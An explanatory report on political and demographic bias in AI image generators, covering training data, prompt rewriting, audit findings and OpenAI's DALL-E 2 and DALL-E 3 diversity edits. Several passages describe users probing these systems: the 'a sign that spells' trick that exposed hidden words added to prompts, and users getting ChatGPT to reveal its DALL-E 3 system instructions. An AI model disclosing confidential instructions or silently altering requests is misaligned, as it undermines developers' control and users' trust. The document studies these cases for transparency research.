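# Political bias and the rules AI developers set for generating images of people

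## How an image generator decides who appears in a picture

AI image generators turn a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. Developers such as OpenAI and Google set rules for how their generators draw people, and those rules have become politically contentious. Some critics object that the pictures repeat stereotypes about sex and race. Others object that the developers' corrections impose a political view, a criticism that spread widely in February 2024 after Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers of the Second World War.

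Both complaints start from the fact that a picture of a person must show traits the request may not mention. Someone who asks for "a picture of a doctor" specifies only an occupation, so the system has to supply the doctor's sex, age and skin colour. A request that leaves open a trait the picture must show is an underspecified prompt. What the system draws when the user has not specified the trait is its default.

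An image generator's default is how often it shows each kind of person when the prompt leaves that open. Generators start from random numbers, so the same prompt gives a different doctor each time, and it takes many pictures to see how often the doctor is a woman. Defaults persist even when the prompt is neutral. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone" on two commercial models, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Each model's pictures were strongly skewed by sex, race and skin tone, and the skews differed between the models. If neutral words produced a natural mix of people that nobody had chosen, both models should have produced something close to it.

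### From the request to the picture

Training data determines much of who appears in a generated picture before the user types anything. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) describes training on images and text from the internet. A model trained this way learns to associate the word "doctor" with the people in pictures that appear with that word. Those pictures include stock photographs, television stills, hospital advertisements and whatever else people upload, so they are not a representative sample of doctors. The developer decides which collections to use, what to remove and how to caption the rest. Even a filter with no demographic purpose can change the mix of people. For example, if sexual images show more women than men, removing them leaves fewer women in the collection.

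After this first round, the developer tunes the model further, a step OpenAI calls "aggressive post-training". Outsiders see almost nothing of this step, but typically the developer shows the model selected examples, or has people or other models score its pictures, and then adjusts it toward the ones that scored well. The model's default pictures of doctors shift toward whatever the graders like, whether that is a varied set of doctors or just young, good-looking ones.

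A language model usually processes the user's request before the image model draws anything. It is first given a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer, and it often expands a short request into a long one, a step called prompt rewriting. *Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) documents this step in DALL-E 3, the generator that OpenAI then offered. The request "generate a banana" became a short paragraph about a ripe, unpeeled banana on a white background, which the image model then drew. "A group of rich people" became "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people" in front of a mansion, while the rewrite of "rich people" didn't mention diversity.

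Steering is any deliberate step by a developer that changes who appears in the pictures. Adding "diverse" to the prompt about rich people in a mansion is a diversity intervention, meaning steering that is supposed to widen the range of people shown. It works only in part, as slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures that Baum and Villasenor made from "a group of rich people" showed a visibly mixed group. When they made 20 pictures of "a successful person", the language model's rewritten prompts named no sex, race or age, so the image model supplied them, and all 20 pictures showed a man who looked young and white. Any plausible collection of photographs of successful people would be far more varied, which suggests that a generator can exaggerate a majority in its training data as well as copy it.

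The system prompt can affect who appears in a picture even when its author was aiming for quality, not demographics. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) tested eight recent generators, four of which use a language model to process the prompt. They wrote 1,024 prompts, from bare occupations such as "a botanist" to long descriptions, and made ten pictures for each. The four systems with language models produced more lopsided demographic mixes at every level of detail. On its own, this is weak evidence, because the eight models differ in other ways too.

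In their better test, the researchers switched off only the system prompt. They decoded the model's internal version of a neutral request back into text and found substantially fewer gendered words than with the system prompt on. The demographic traits in the decoded text matched those in the finished pictures 64% of the time. Some of that agreement must be chance, since with two sexes, unrelated guesses would often match. Still, a fair part of the choice seems to happen in language, before any drawing begins.

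Stereotypes can also be corrected at the same layer. Park and colleagues built a system called FairPro, in which the language model identifies the stereotypes a particular request is likely to trigger and writes a new system prompt to counter them. It keeps any details the user specified, so "a female data engineer" remains female while her age and ethnicity vary. FairPro needs no retraining, so a developer that wanted a different mix of doctors in its images could get one very quickly. It increased computation by about 5% on one model and 23% on another, and scores for following the prompt barely changed.

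OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the developer's published report on the system's tests, risks and safeguards, describes several checks on image generation. Automatic classifiers screen the request and can block it before it reaches the image model. A second model then monitors all the text and images going in, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI kept these checks for the later ChatGPT Images 2.5.

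Safety filters exist to block things like violent and sexual images, so a prompt like "a doctor" passes through them. But they can also affect who appears. A developer may block images of certain real people, or of people altogether, as Google did for a time in 2024. If a check on finished pictures wrongly blocked one group more often than another, that group would appear less often in the output, even if no one intended it.

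An image generator can also change a request instead of refusing or fulfilling it. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has an optional thinking mode, in which the system can search the web and reason before it draws, and OpenAI trained that mode to turn forbidden requests into permitted ones. The company tested both modes on prompts written to provoke violations. Before counting what the gates would catch, 22.0% of the pictures made in the ordinary mode broke its rules, compared with 6.7% in thinking mode. Few people would object to changing requests for safety, but the same technique could also change requests for other reasons, giving users pictures slightly different from what they asked for.

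How much of this an outsider can see depends on how the developer connects the chatbot to the image model. DALL-E 3 was a separate model. The chatbot sent it a written prompt, and it made the picture by diffusion, starting from visual noise and removing the noise step by step. In March 2025 OpenAI put image generation inside the chat model itself. In the system card for that release, OpenAI (2025) describes the new method as autoregressive, meaning that the model produces the picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before it.

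A developer can control a single model more easily than separate models for rewriting the prompt and drawing the picture. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the old gap between those two steps caused errors such as elephants appearing in pictures when the user had asked for none. But combining the steps probably makes steering harder for everyone else to detect. A separate image model needs a written prompt, which the company can show to the user, while a combined model can draw a doctor as a man or a woman without first putting that choice into words.

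### What mix to aim for

A developer can change the default at any of these points, but it needs a demographic target, which is the mix of people it wants the images to show. The developer could accept whatever mix the training data produces. It could match an occupation's workforce in one country, that country's whole population, or the world's population. It could give every group an equal share. For requests about the past, it could follow the historical record of who took part.

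Official figures show how far apart these are. In the United States, 39.2% of active physicians in 2025 were female and 55.8% were white, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard 2026 Key Findings* (2026). That count puts Hispanic doctors in their own category, and the race of 8.5% of doctors is unknown. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a household survey and counts white Hispanic people as white. Its 2025 averages cover surgeons and "other physicians" separately; weighting the two by size gives about 41% women and 66% white people.

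Women made up 50.9% of the US population in July 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *United States* page. White people made up 72.3%, or 56.1% excluding those who are Hispanic. *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex* (GBD 2023 Human Resources for Health Collaborators, 2026) estimates that 43.9% of doctors worldwide were female in 2023, with an uncertainty range of 34.5% to 53.2%.

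Out of 100 pictures of "a doctor", then:

| Target | Pictures of women | Pictures of white people |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the training data yields | Differs by model | Differs by model |
| US doctors | 39 or 41, depending on the source | 56 without Hispanic people, 66 with them |
| US population | 51 | 56 without Hispanic people, 72 with them |
| The world's doctors | 44 | No official count |
| The world's population | About 50 | No official count |
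| Equal shares | 50 | 20, if there are five racial groups |
| Historical record: US doctors in 2011 | 34 | Depends on the definition, as above |
| Historical record: doctors who signed the Declaration of Independence | 0 | 100 |

In the column for women, a developer that switches from the US workforce to the US population has to change about a dozen of the hundred doctors from men to women. But the workforce share varies by specialty. Women are 67.2% of American pediatricians and 7.0% of orthopedic surgeons in the AAMC figures, so a developer matching the workforce would need very different numbers for a picture of a doctor with a small child and a picture of a doctor repairing a hip. The share also changes over time. The 34 in the table comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Women as a percent of total employed in selected occupations, 2011* (2012), and a target based on it would now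 be several points off.

Race is a harder case, because the answer depends on who counts as white. If "white" excludes Hispanic people, white people are about 61% of US doctors whose race is known and 56% of the population. If it includes white Hispanic people, the figures are 66% of doctors and 72% of the population. A developer that wanted its pictures of doctors to match the population would therefore show a smaller share of white doctors than the profession has under the first definition, and a larger share under the second. The two counts of doctors come from different sources, which may explain some of the reversal, but most of it is probably because Hispanic people are 20.5% of the population and only 6.8% of doctors. Matching pictures to these statistics is also difficult because pictures show skin and features, while the statistics record how people identify.

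No worldwide figure for white people exists because "white" is an official category in some countries and not in others. Equal shares also depend on the categories used, since each group's share shrinks as more groups are listed. The Census Bureau's page lists five single races, which gives each of them 20 pictures in 100. If Hispanic is added as a sixth group, each gets about 17.

Researchers who measure bias also have to choose a target, and that choice can be easy to miss. Park and colleagues use a bias score that runs from 0 to 1 and measures distance from equal shares. If a generator matched the American medical profession exactly, with 39 women in every 100 doctors, it would get 0.22 on a simple two-sex version of such a score (the distance from 50, divided by 50). Someone who thinks pictures should match the workforce would consider the same generator unbiased.

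The choice of target depends on what the picture is for, so more data would not settle it, though better counts could narrow the range for the world's doctors or reconcile the two American sources. A newspaper illustrating an article on the medical profession has reason to match the workforce. A school making a careers poster may want its pupils to see themselves in it, which favors matching the population or showing groups in equal shares. Matching the workforce can be criticized for repeating, in picture after picture, the effects of whatever kept people out of the profession, and equal shares for misstating who does the job. Place also matters. Baum and Villasenor argue that street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should show the mix of people typical of each city. The prompt "a picture of a doctor" doesn't specify a place, and a developer with users everywhere cannot assume that they all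 mean an American doctor.

The people at a company who choose the photographs, filters and graders influence how many of the doctors in its generated pictures are women, although they don't make those choices with doctors in mind. Leaving the training data's mix alone is still attractive because nobody at the company then has to decide what that share should be.

Any target for who appears, such as a set share of women among doctors, applies only across many pictures. A user who asks for one picture of a doctor cannot tell from it whether the developer influenced the result.

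In the cases that follow, developers and the governments that now want a say face three questions. What mix of people, if any, should a generator aim for when the user hasn't specified one? Should the company, the user or the state decide that? What should the company tell its users?

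## What audits found in the pictures image models produce

Researchers measure a generator's default by requesting the same thing many times and counting who appears. They call this an audit, and most of the argument for steering relies on audits. The first influential audits came out between November 2022 and June 2023 and concentrated on Stable Diffusion, a generator that anyone can download and run on their own computer.

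### The early audits

For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by an occupation. They made 100 pictures for each of ten occupations and compared them with US labor statistics. Every picture of a nurse, housekeeper or flight attendant showed a woman. Of the software developers pictured, 99% appeared white, compared with 56% of US software developers. Sometimes the pictures reversed a difference found in the statistics. Most of the chefs pictured were white and most of the cooks weren't, although white people make up a larger share of American cooks than of American chefs.

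Other prompts produced cruder stereotypes. "A poor person" and "a thug" gave dark-skinned faces, and "a terrorist" gave bearded men with brown skin. Rewording didn't reliably help, since "a white poor person" still produced mostly darker-skinned people, some with blue eyes. Bianchi and colleagues deliberately picked striking cases to alert people to the risk, so their pictures prove that extreme skews exist but can't show how common they are.

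A larger audit gives a better idea of that. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Bias*, tested 146 occupations on two versions of Stable Diffusion and on OpenAI's DALL-E 2. They ranked the occupations by the share of women among US workers, split the list into fifths, and compared each fifth with the pictures. All figures are percentages of women:

| Occupations | US workers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
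|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth with the fewest women | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Second fifth | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Fifth with the most women | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

The columns for the generators are approximate because they count pictures that resemble those the systems produced when a prompt mentioned a woman. Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to the real share of women in the occupations with the fewest and the most women, but fell well below it where the sexes are nearly balanced. DALL-E 2 showed too few women in every group of occupations. Black workers were also underrepresented. They hold 22.1% of jobs in the fifth of occupations where they are most common, but the three systems' figures for those occupations were 16.8%, 16.1% and 4.5%.

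DALL-E 2's result is odd, because Bianchi and colleagues had found that its pictures of occupations showed a range of skin tones and of masculine and feminine features. They attributed this variety to OpenAI's safeguards. Luccioni and colleagues used the system through its programming interface and could not check whether OpenAI was changing their prompts.

Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* brought the subject to a wider public in June 2023. The reporters used Stable Diffusion to make 300 pictures for each of 14 jobs and three words related to crime, 5,100 in all. Women made up about 3% of the pictured judges, compared with 34% of real American judges. People with darker skin made up 70% of the pictured fast-food workers, although 70% of American fast-food workers are white. They also made up more than 80% of the pictured inmates, although people of color are less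 than half of the federal prison population. The racial mix of the pictured chief executives and lawyers was close to the real one.

### What amplification means

Researchers call it amplification when a model's pictures are more skewed than the baseline they are compared with. The baseline can be the workforce, as in these three audits, or the model's training images. The choice matters because a model that exactly reproduced the skew in its training images would still look biased when compared with the workforce.

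Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, made the comparison with training images. Stable Diffusion learned from LAION, a public collection of web images and captions, so they could look up the images whose captions mention a given occupation. They measured how far the share of women is from 50% in the generated pictures, and subtracted the same distance for the training images:

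amplification = |women in generated pictures − 50| − |women in training images − 50|

Women were 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those in the generated pictures. The distance from an even split therefore grew from 25 to 40 percentage points, an amplification of 15 points. Across 62 occupations and four prompts, with 500 pictures for each combination, amplification averaged 12.57 points.

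But much of this came from the way people write captions, since they tend to mention someone's sex when it's unexpected. Captions stated the sex of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. A short prompt like "a mechanic" resembles the captions that leave sex out, which are mostly for pictures of men. Among the engineers whose captions didn't mention sex, 10% were women, the same share as in the generated pictures.

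Seshadri and colleagues then made the comparison fairer in stages. Average amplification fell to 8.66 points when they excluded training captions that state a sex, and to 4.35 when they also chose captions worded like the prompts. It fell to 0.68 when they used training captions as the prompts, but that figure is low partly because many of those captions specify a man or a woman. For captions that don't, amplification was 2.05 points.

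Roughly a third of the original effect remains in the fairest comparison that still uses ordinary prompts, and it was statistically clear for only two of the four. The gap between the pictures and the workforce is still as large, and someone who asks for an engineer gets a woman one time in ten. But the likely remedy changes, because if the model is mostly copying images whose captions leave sex out, a developer could rewrite the captions before training and might not need to edit anyone's prompt.

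The finding also makes it harder to argue that developers should leave the training data's mix alone, because that mix is 25% or 10% women depending on which captions are counted. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) faced the same problem with lawyers. Its researchers judged the baseline in the training data too complex to estimate and studied only how the model's settings changed the result.

### More recent models

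Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, tested whether successive versions of Stable Diffusion had improved. They made 8,000 pictures with four versions, covering 20 occupations and five phrasings of each prompt. Men appeared in 77.0% of pictures from version 1.5, 77.3% from version 2.1, 81.0% from SDXL and 70.1% from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Women are 48% of American scientists by the count they used, but they were only between 1% and 18% of the scientists in the pictures. OpenAI's GPT-image-1 did somewhat better in a small side test, drawing men in 80% of its 20 pictures of programmers, compared with at least 97% for the Stable Diffusion versions.

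Gupta and Brown use "amplification" for any shortfall of women, while Seshadri and colleagues use it for the exaggeration of an existing majority. In Gupta and Brown's figures, women are 87% of American nurses but 60% of the nurses that SDXL drew, which they count as a gap of 27 points. With the workforce as the baseline, the formula of Seshadri and colleagues counts it as a 27-point reduction in bias, since 60% is closer to an even split. A developer correcting a general lean toward men would add women in every occupation, while one correcting exaggerated majorities would add women among the engineers and men among the nurses.

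Some current models draw women more often than men. In the 3,200 pictures that *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* collected from requests like "a person", Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew women 93.7% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men 70.6% of the time. The OpenAI model's results varied widely with the wording, from 99.2% men for "a human being" to 72.5% women for "someone". *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) tested six open models on hospital jobs and found that one, FLUX.1-dev, drew mostly women in most roles, although surgeons remained mostly men across the six.

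The pictures are more consistently skewed by race than by sex. Software classed about 96% of the people in the *Neutral Prompts* pictures as white. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men* (2026) compared pictures from eight Western and Chinese models with the world's population. Two models were roughly balanced by sex, but none came close to matching the population by race. Excluding the worst model, between 23% and 74% of each model's pictures would have had to show someone of a different race to match. *BiasIG* (2026) found that all but the oldest of eight open models were fairly balanced by sex but much less balanced by race.

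Most of these comparisons with the workforce use American figures. *BAFIS* (2026) compared several generators with German employment statistics and found no added bias by sex, but a stronger ethnic skew when the prompts were in German. Whether an audit finds that a model amplifies bias therefore depends partly on which country's figures it uses, though not amplifying bias doesn't make a model fair.

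In December 2025, Google's Nano Banana Pro was accused of producing "white saviour" images, a critical term for pictures in which a white outsider rescues helpless Africans. The Guardian's *Google's AI Nano Banana Pro accused of generating racialised 'white saviour' visuals* reported that tens of requests for "volunteer helps children in Africa" produced a white woman surrounded by Black children in all but two cases, often in front of grass-roofed huts. Some pictures also carried the logos of large charities.

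The white volunteers may reflect a general default rather than anything the model learned about aid. Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, also known as Nano Banana, drew a young white woman for almost any neutral request. If the Pro model shares that default, it would probably draw the same volunteer in Norway, and running the prompt with other countries would be an easy check. The huts are harder to explain this way. They resemble a 2022 result from Bianchi and colleagues, who asked Stable Diffusion for "an African man and his mansion" and got a simple hut.

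Image models don't always draw the traits a prompt names, which weakens a common argument against steering, that users who dislike a default can always ask for what they want. *Prompt fidelity of ChatGPT4o / Dall-E3 text-to-image visualisations* (Spennemann, 2025) compared pictures with the detailed prompts that ChatGPT had written for DALL-E 3, and found that the model drew 15.6% of the stated details wrongly. Of 58 museum curators described as middle-aged, 19 looked under 30. In an earlier study by Spennemann, 6.3% of the pictures showed the wrong sex when the prompt had stated one. OpenAI has since replaced that system, and newer ones may well follow instructions better.

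### Labelling people who do not exist

Audits of the same model, SDXL, gave conflicting results about the sex of the people it draws. Gupta and Brown found that 81% were men, while *BiasIG* found the model fairly balanced. *Beyond the Prompt* found that SDXL drew mostly men in hospital jobs but drew every nurse as a woman, whereas Gupta and Brown counted 40% of its nurses as men.

Different prompts may explain some of this, but labelling is probably a large part of it. A person in a generated picture has no sex or race to look up, so any label has to be based on appearance. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a program developed on real photographs, with a setting that makes it return an answer even when it can't find a face. One author checked 50 random pictures and agreed with 48 of the labels. The study covered 20 occupations, so a sample of that size would include only two or three nurses.

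DeepFace may also have mislabelled some of the women in Gupta and Brown's images as men. They found that only 22% of the social workers drawn by Stable Diffusion 1.5 were women, whereas in Bloomberg's count most of Stable Diffusion's social workers were women with darker skin. Bloomberg's reporters labelled the sex of all 5,100 people by hand because software often mistakes women of color for men. If DeepFace made that mistake, it would barely affect the results for programmers, nearly all of whom were men anyway, but it could seriously distort Gupta and Brown's most surprising result, that 57.6% of the people in ten traditionally female jobs were men.

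Race is even harder to label. Bianchi and colleagues used CLIP, a model that converts images into lists of numbers. They averaged the numbers for photos of people who identified as white, Black or Asian, then gave each generated face the label of the closest average, so every face had to fit one of those three groups. CLIP is also a component of Stable Diffusion, so if it associates software developers with white people, that association could affect both the picture and the label.

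Measuring skin color avoids racial categories but creates other problems. Bloomberg averaged the color of each face and sorted the results into six skin types, while warning that skin tone is not race. Its comparison of dark-skinned fast-food workers with white ones therefore suggests a large distortion but not its exact size. Lighting and makeup also change the measurement. In *Neutral Prompts*, DeepFace classed 95.9% of the people Gemini drew as white and none as Black or Asian. Yet their measured skin was noticeably darker and more varied than in the pictures from OpenAI's model, partly because Gemini put blush on many of the women.

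Luccioni and colleagues tried to avoid labeling people with fixed categories. They made 2,040 pictures from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, and had software sort them into 24 groups by visual similarity. Then they checked which group each picture of a worker fell into. Just over 40% of the workers fell into a single group, which came largely from prompts for white men. But the method relies on how the generators depict, for example, Black women, so a picture of a Black woman who looks different from those depictions could end up in another group.

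A few disputed faces can't explain Bloomberg's gap for judges, 3% against 34%, and people checked every picture. The four-point difference between two versions of Stable Diffusion is much less reliable, because it is small and software labelled the pictures.

### Do the pictures change what people believe?

Skewed pictures are a problem only if they do harm, and the audits rely mostly on other research for evidence of that. Bianchi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which repeated exposure to stereotyped images predicted discrimination and hostility, whether or not the images were real. They also cite a 1995 experiment in which Black students did worse on exams under the pressure of stereotypes about their abilities, but that experiment did not involve pictures. Bloomberg quotes Heather Hiles, the chair of Black Girls Code, who said that people who don't see themselves in images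 may conclude that they don't belong. None of the three early audits showed its pictures to viewers and measured what they believed afterward.

Pictures may matter more than words. *Neutral Prompts* cites a 2024 *Nature* paper by Guilbeault and colleagues, which reported that gender bias is stronger in online images than in the accompanying text, on sites including Google and Wikipedia. That finding concerns what appears online, though, and the effect of AI-made pictures on beliefs depends on things an audit doesn't measure. A newspaper reader sees one picture of a judge among many ordinary photographs, after an editor has chosen it and perhaps rejected several others, whereas an auditor sees 300 in a row. The combined effect can still be large, since users of the design service Canva had made 114 million images with Stable Diffusion by mid-2023.

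Biased pictures can do harm even if they don't gradually change what people believe. Bloomberg's sources worried about police using image generators to sketch suspects. A model that associates crime with dark skin could point a witness toward an innocent person. A female judge who asks for a picture of a judge and keeps getting men is getting a worse product than her male colleagues.

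## OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3: from hidden prompt edits to disclosed ones

In July 2022, four months before the first of these audits came out, OpenAI began editing users' prompts to change who appears in its pictures. It had already steered DALL-E 2 once, through the training data. In a post on how it prepared that data, OpenAI reported that filtering out violent and sexual images had the side effect of making the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions, but "man" only 6% less frequent. Researchers tested the consequences on GLIDE, an earlier image model. For the prompt "a ceo", a version trained on unfiltered images drew more men than women, and a version trained on filtered images drew almost only men.

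OpenAI corrected this by giving more weight to the kinds of image that the filters removed too often. If a filter removes 75% of the dog photos and 50% of the cat photos from an even collection, cats outnumber dogs two to one, and counting each remaining dog photo twice during training restores the balance. With this weighting, both words returned to within about 1% of their original frequency. But the method corrected only the skew that filtering had added to the collection's existing one, and a model trained on the unfiltered images still drew most chief executives as men.

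### The July 2022 change

On July 18, 2022, OpenAI announced "a new technique" to make DALL-E's pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". The company applied it when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". Two days later, OpenAI began inviting a million people from its waiting list. Its announcement, *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), repeated the claim with "CEO" as the example. Neither post explained the technique.

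OpenAI's only evidence was an internal evaluation in which users were "12x more likely" to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. The company gave no starting figure, number of users or list of prompts. At most about 8% of users can have said so before the change, since 12 times a larger share would exceed 100%. A rise from 8% to 96% would fit the claim, but so would a rise from 1% to 12%, after which most users would still not have said so. The evaluation also didn't test the announced aim of reflecting the world's population, because someone looking at a few firefighters can notice that they vary but can't tell whether they match that population. Users can also notice variety in pictures that leave out half of what they asked for.

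Users worked out the technique almost immediately. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) recounts that Andy Baio gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" on the day of the announcement. Some of the pictures showed people holding signs with words like "woman", "Africa", "black" and "Asian". Richard Zhang of Adobe Research tried "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman holding a sign reading "BLACK", according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022). The obvious explanation was that OpenAI had added "black" to the end of the prompt, so the model received "a person holding a sign that says black".

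The trick worked because image models tend to write words from the prompt into the picture. AI Weirdness' *Reading tea leaves* gives the example of a Halifax pier covered in messy versions of the word "Halifax". Jamie Simon, a researcher at Berkeley, told New Scientist that coherent text rarely appeared in generated images unless it was in the prompt. A legible "BLACK" was therefore strong evidence of an added word. But the signs couldn't show how often OpenAI added words, because people mostly share pictures where a trick works.

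An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that the company modified "underspecified" prompts, adding a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population". The company refused to give the magazine access to run its own tests.

Taken literally, these weights would make about half of the firefighters in DALL-E 2's images women, whatever the workforce looks like in the user's country. Most would be Asian, because more than half of the world's people live in Asia. It is unclear whether DALL-E 2 ever produced this mix. There is no worldwide count of people by race, so OpenAI must have chosen its own categories and estimated their sizes, but it published neither the categories nor the estimates.

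### The objections to DALL-E 2's edits

Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute objected to the secrecy, telling New Scientist that it left the public unable to assess how much bias the models had inherited. Luccioni and colleagues ran into this problem when they audited DALL-E 2.

Sandra Wachter of Oxford called the change "a sticking plaster" that made the system seem less biased while the culture behind the training data stayed the same. Offert and Phan similarly wrote that OpenAI "did not fix the model but the user". They expected anyone comparing images from before and after the change to see a real improvement, but argued that the edit hid the model's bias toward white people and mainly served OpenAI's business.

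Casey Fiesler, who studies AI ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, accepted much of this but still defended the edit. In The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases*, Fiesler called it "a band-aid" but "better than nothing", since people see the pictures and not the model's inner workings. That seems right about the pictures, because someone who asks for a CEO gets a more varied set of people whether the variety comes from the training data or from an added word. Wachter's criticism would matter more if the edit led OpenAI to neglect the data, but Fiesler suspected that work on the data was already under way.

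Fiesler also asked what was wrong with "reflecting a better world than what we have". OpenAI's defense was instead about accuracy. Pictures in which half the firefighters are women match the share of women in the world's population, but not among its firefighters. Someone who wants pictures to show the world as it is could therefore accept OpenAI's reason in principle and still reject the result. Fiesler's reason requires agreeing on what a better world would look like.

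Other users complained that the edits made DALL-E 2 less faithful to their requests. In *DALLE - OpenAI is changing users prompts to be more diverse*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant called it a huge problem that the company changed prompts without consent. Another linked to an album of pictures made from the prompt "Mario as a real Italian man", in which DALL-E 2 had apparently changed the specified ethnicity. If prompt edits caused the change, OpenAI was not limiting them to the underspecified prompts it had described. But a single album is weak evidence, because image models also get specified details wrong even when prompts are unedited. A third user had noticed the ethnicity of storyboard characters varying at random, and thought "no default ethnicity" was a fairer description than forced diversity. Random variation is still inconvenient when the same character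 has to appear in every panel.

### DALL-E 3's rewritten prompts

OpenAI was much more open about the next version. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (October 2023) reported on an early trial with more than 100,000 requests, in which the people pictured were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI called this the model's default, but the trial doesn't quite establish that, because some users presumably asked for young white women.

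The female majority is surprising after audits in which most of the workers pictured were men. OpenAI had relaxed its broad filters on sexual and violent images, partly to include more women in the training data, and this may explain some of the difference. The requests also differed, since auditors enter prompts such as "a programmer", while people trying a new tool may prefer fantasy heroines and fashion portraits.

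OpenAI responded by changing the instructions for ChatGPT, the chatbot that wrote the prompts for DALL-E 3. The company wrote that it had "consciously chosen" to show groups more diversely when the user didn't specify their composition. It no longer claimed to be matching the world's population, and it named no other demographic target. This explanation is more candid because it presents diversity as OpenAI's own choice, but it gives outsiders no demographic standard for checking the pictures.

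The method also changed, from adding a word or two to the prompt in DALL-E 2 to having ChatGPT write a whole new description for DALL-E 3. This rewriting had a technical purpose as well. OpenAI had trained DALL-E 3 on long, detailed captions. Betker, Goh and colleagues found in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* that such training made image models follow prompts better. A model trained this way works best with long prompts, but most people type short ones. ChatGPT therefore already had to invent details for a prompt like "a portrait of a veterinarian", and the tuned instructions made it vary the veterinarian as well as the scene.

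The Decoder published what appeared to be these instructions, which users could get by asking for them. They required ChatGPT to specify gender and race "in an unbiased way" in areas of traditional bias, such as professions. OpenAI hadn't confirmed the text, but users with different accounts got the same version, so the chatbot is unlikely to have invented it.

OpenAI tested six versions of the rewriting step. It compared ChatGPT's original instructions with the tuned ones, and tried each with and without a second language model that rewrote the prompt again before DALL-E 3 received it:

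| Second rewrite | Original instructions | Tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 (released) |
| By GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| By a specially trained GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

The scores combine accuracy on several tasks that represent what OpenAI considered ideal behavior, and the company warned that the scores are meaningful only relative to each other. A score of 64.0 doesn't mean that 64% of the pictures were diverse. OpenAI tested for demographic bias by checking whether the rewritten text added race and gender to the prompts that needed them, and in what proportions. A higher score means closer agreement with OpenAI's own standard, but the company didn't publish the proportions it wanted.

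OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0. Tuning the instructions had gained 3.2 points, and the best second rewrite would have added another 13.1. The company cited trade-offs in "latency, performance, and user experience". A second rewrite makes users wait longer because another model has to finish writing before image generation can start. OpenAI didn't report how long the delay would have been, so outsiders can't judge whether it was worth avoiding. Still, the decision suggests that OpenAI was willing to give up a good deal of diversity for a faster product.

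### What the rewriting cost

OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could change the meaning of a prompt, introduce its own biases and go against what the user wanted. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human traits to nonhuman things. One prompt asked for tiny potato kings in front of a palace made of golden potatoes, and the rewritten version put a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens.

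Adding a trait to one person in a prompt can also change the rest of the picture, and by different amounts for different groups. When OpenAI added "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, the park changed too. In another test, a prompt described a woman playing the violin next to a male guitarist. Calling the guitarist Asian made the violinist look Asian as well, but calling him African had no such effect.

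The company also admitted that its default might not match the population of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region". A racially mixed group of office workers might look ordinary in London but odd in Lagos and Seoul. OpenAI hoped to help users customize the rewriting so that they could correct for this, but they could do so only if they knew their prompts were being rewritten.

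*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured how much automatic prompt rewriting interfered with what users wanted. In December 2023, the researchers showed each of 1,893 people a picture and asked them to reproduce it in at least ten attempts. Participants used DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 with its usual rewriting, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave prompts unchanged. DALL-E 3 with the hidden instruction produced closer matches than DALL-E 2, as measured by software, and the usual rewriting erased 58% of that improvement.

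The true loss may be somewhat larger, because the hidden instruction didn't stop all rewriting. But the experiment tested rewriting in general, not diversity interventions, and the targets were things like business images and architectural photographs. It also favored following prompts literally, since every participant had an exact picture to copy. Someone who types "a veterinarian" often has no particular veterinarian in mind. Casey Newton argued in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* that when a chatbot has no information about who the user is or what they expect, offering several different people is more likely to satisfy them the first time.

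### Who could see the rewritten prompt

Programmers who used DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's programming interface (API) could read the rewritten prompt, which the API returned with each picture in a field called "revised_prompt". A developer quoted OpenAI's documentation on this in the forum thread *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*. Microsoft also sold access to the model, and its *What is prompt transformation?* includes a sample response with the same field. In *For Dalle-3 API users. Automatic prompt modification is a deep rabbit hole!*, another developer, who had never seen the field with DALL-E 2, described finding it after asking for "images of ducks".

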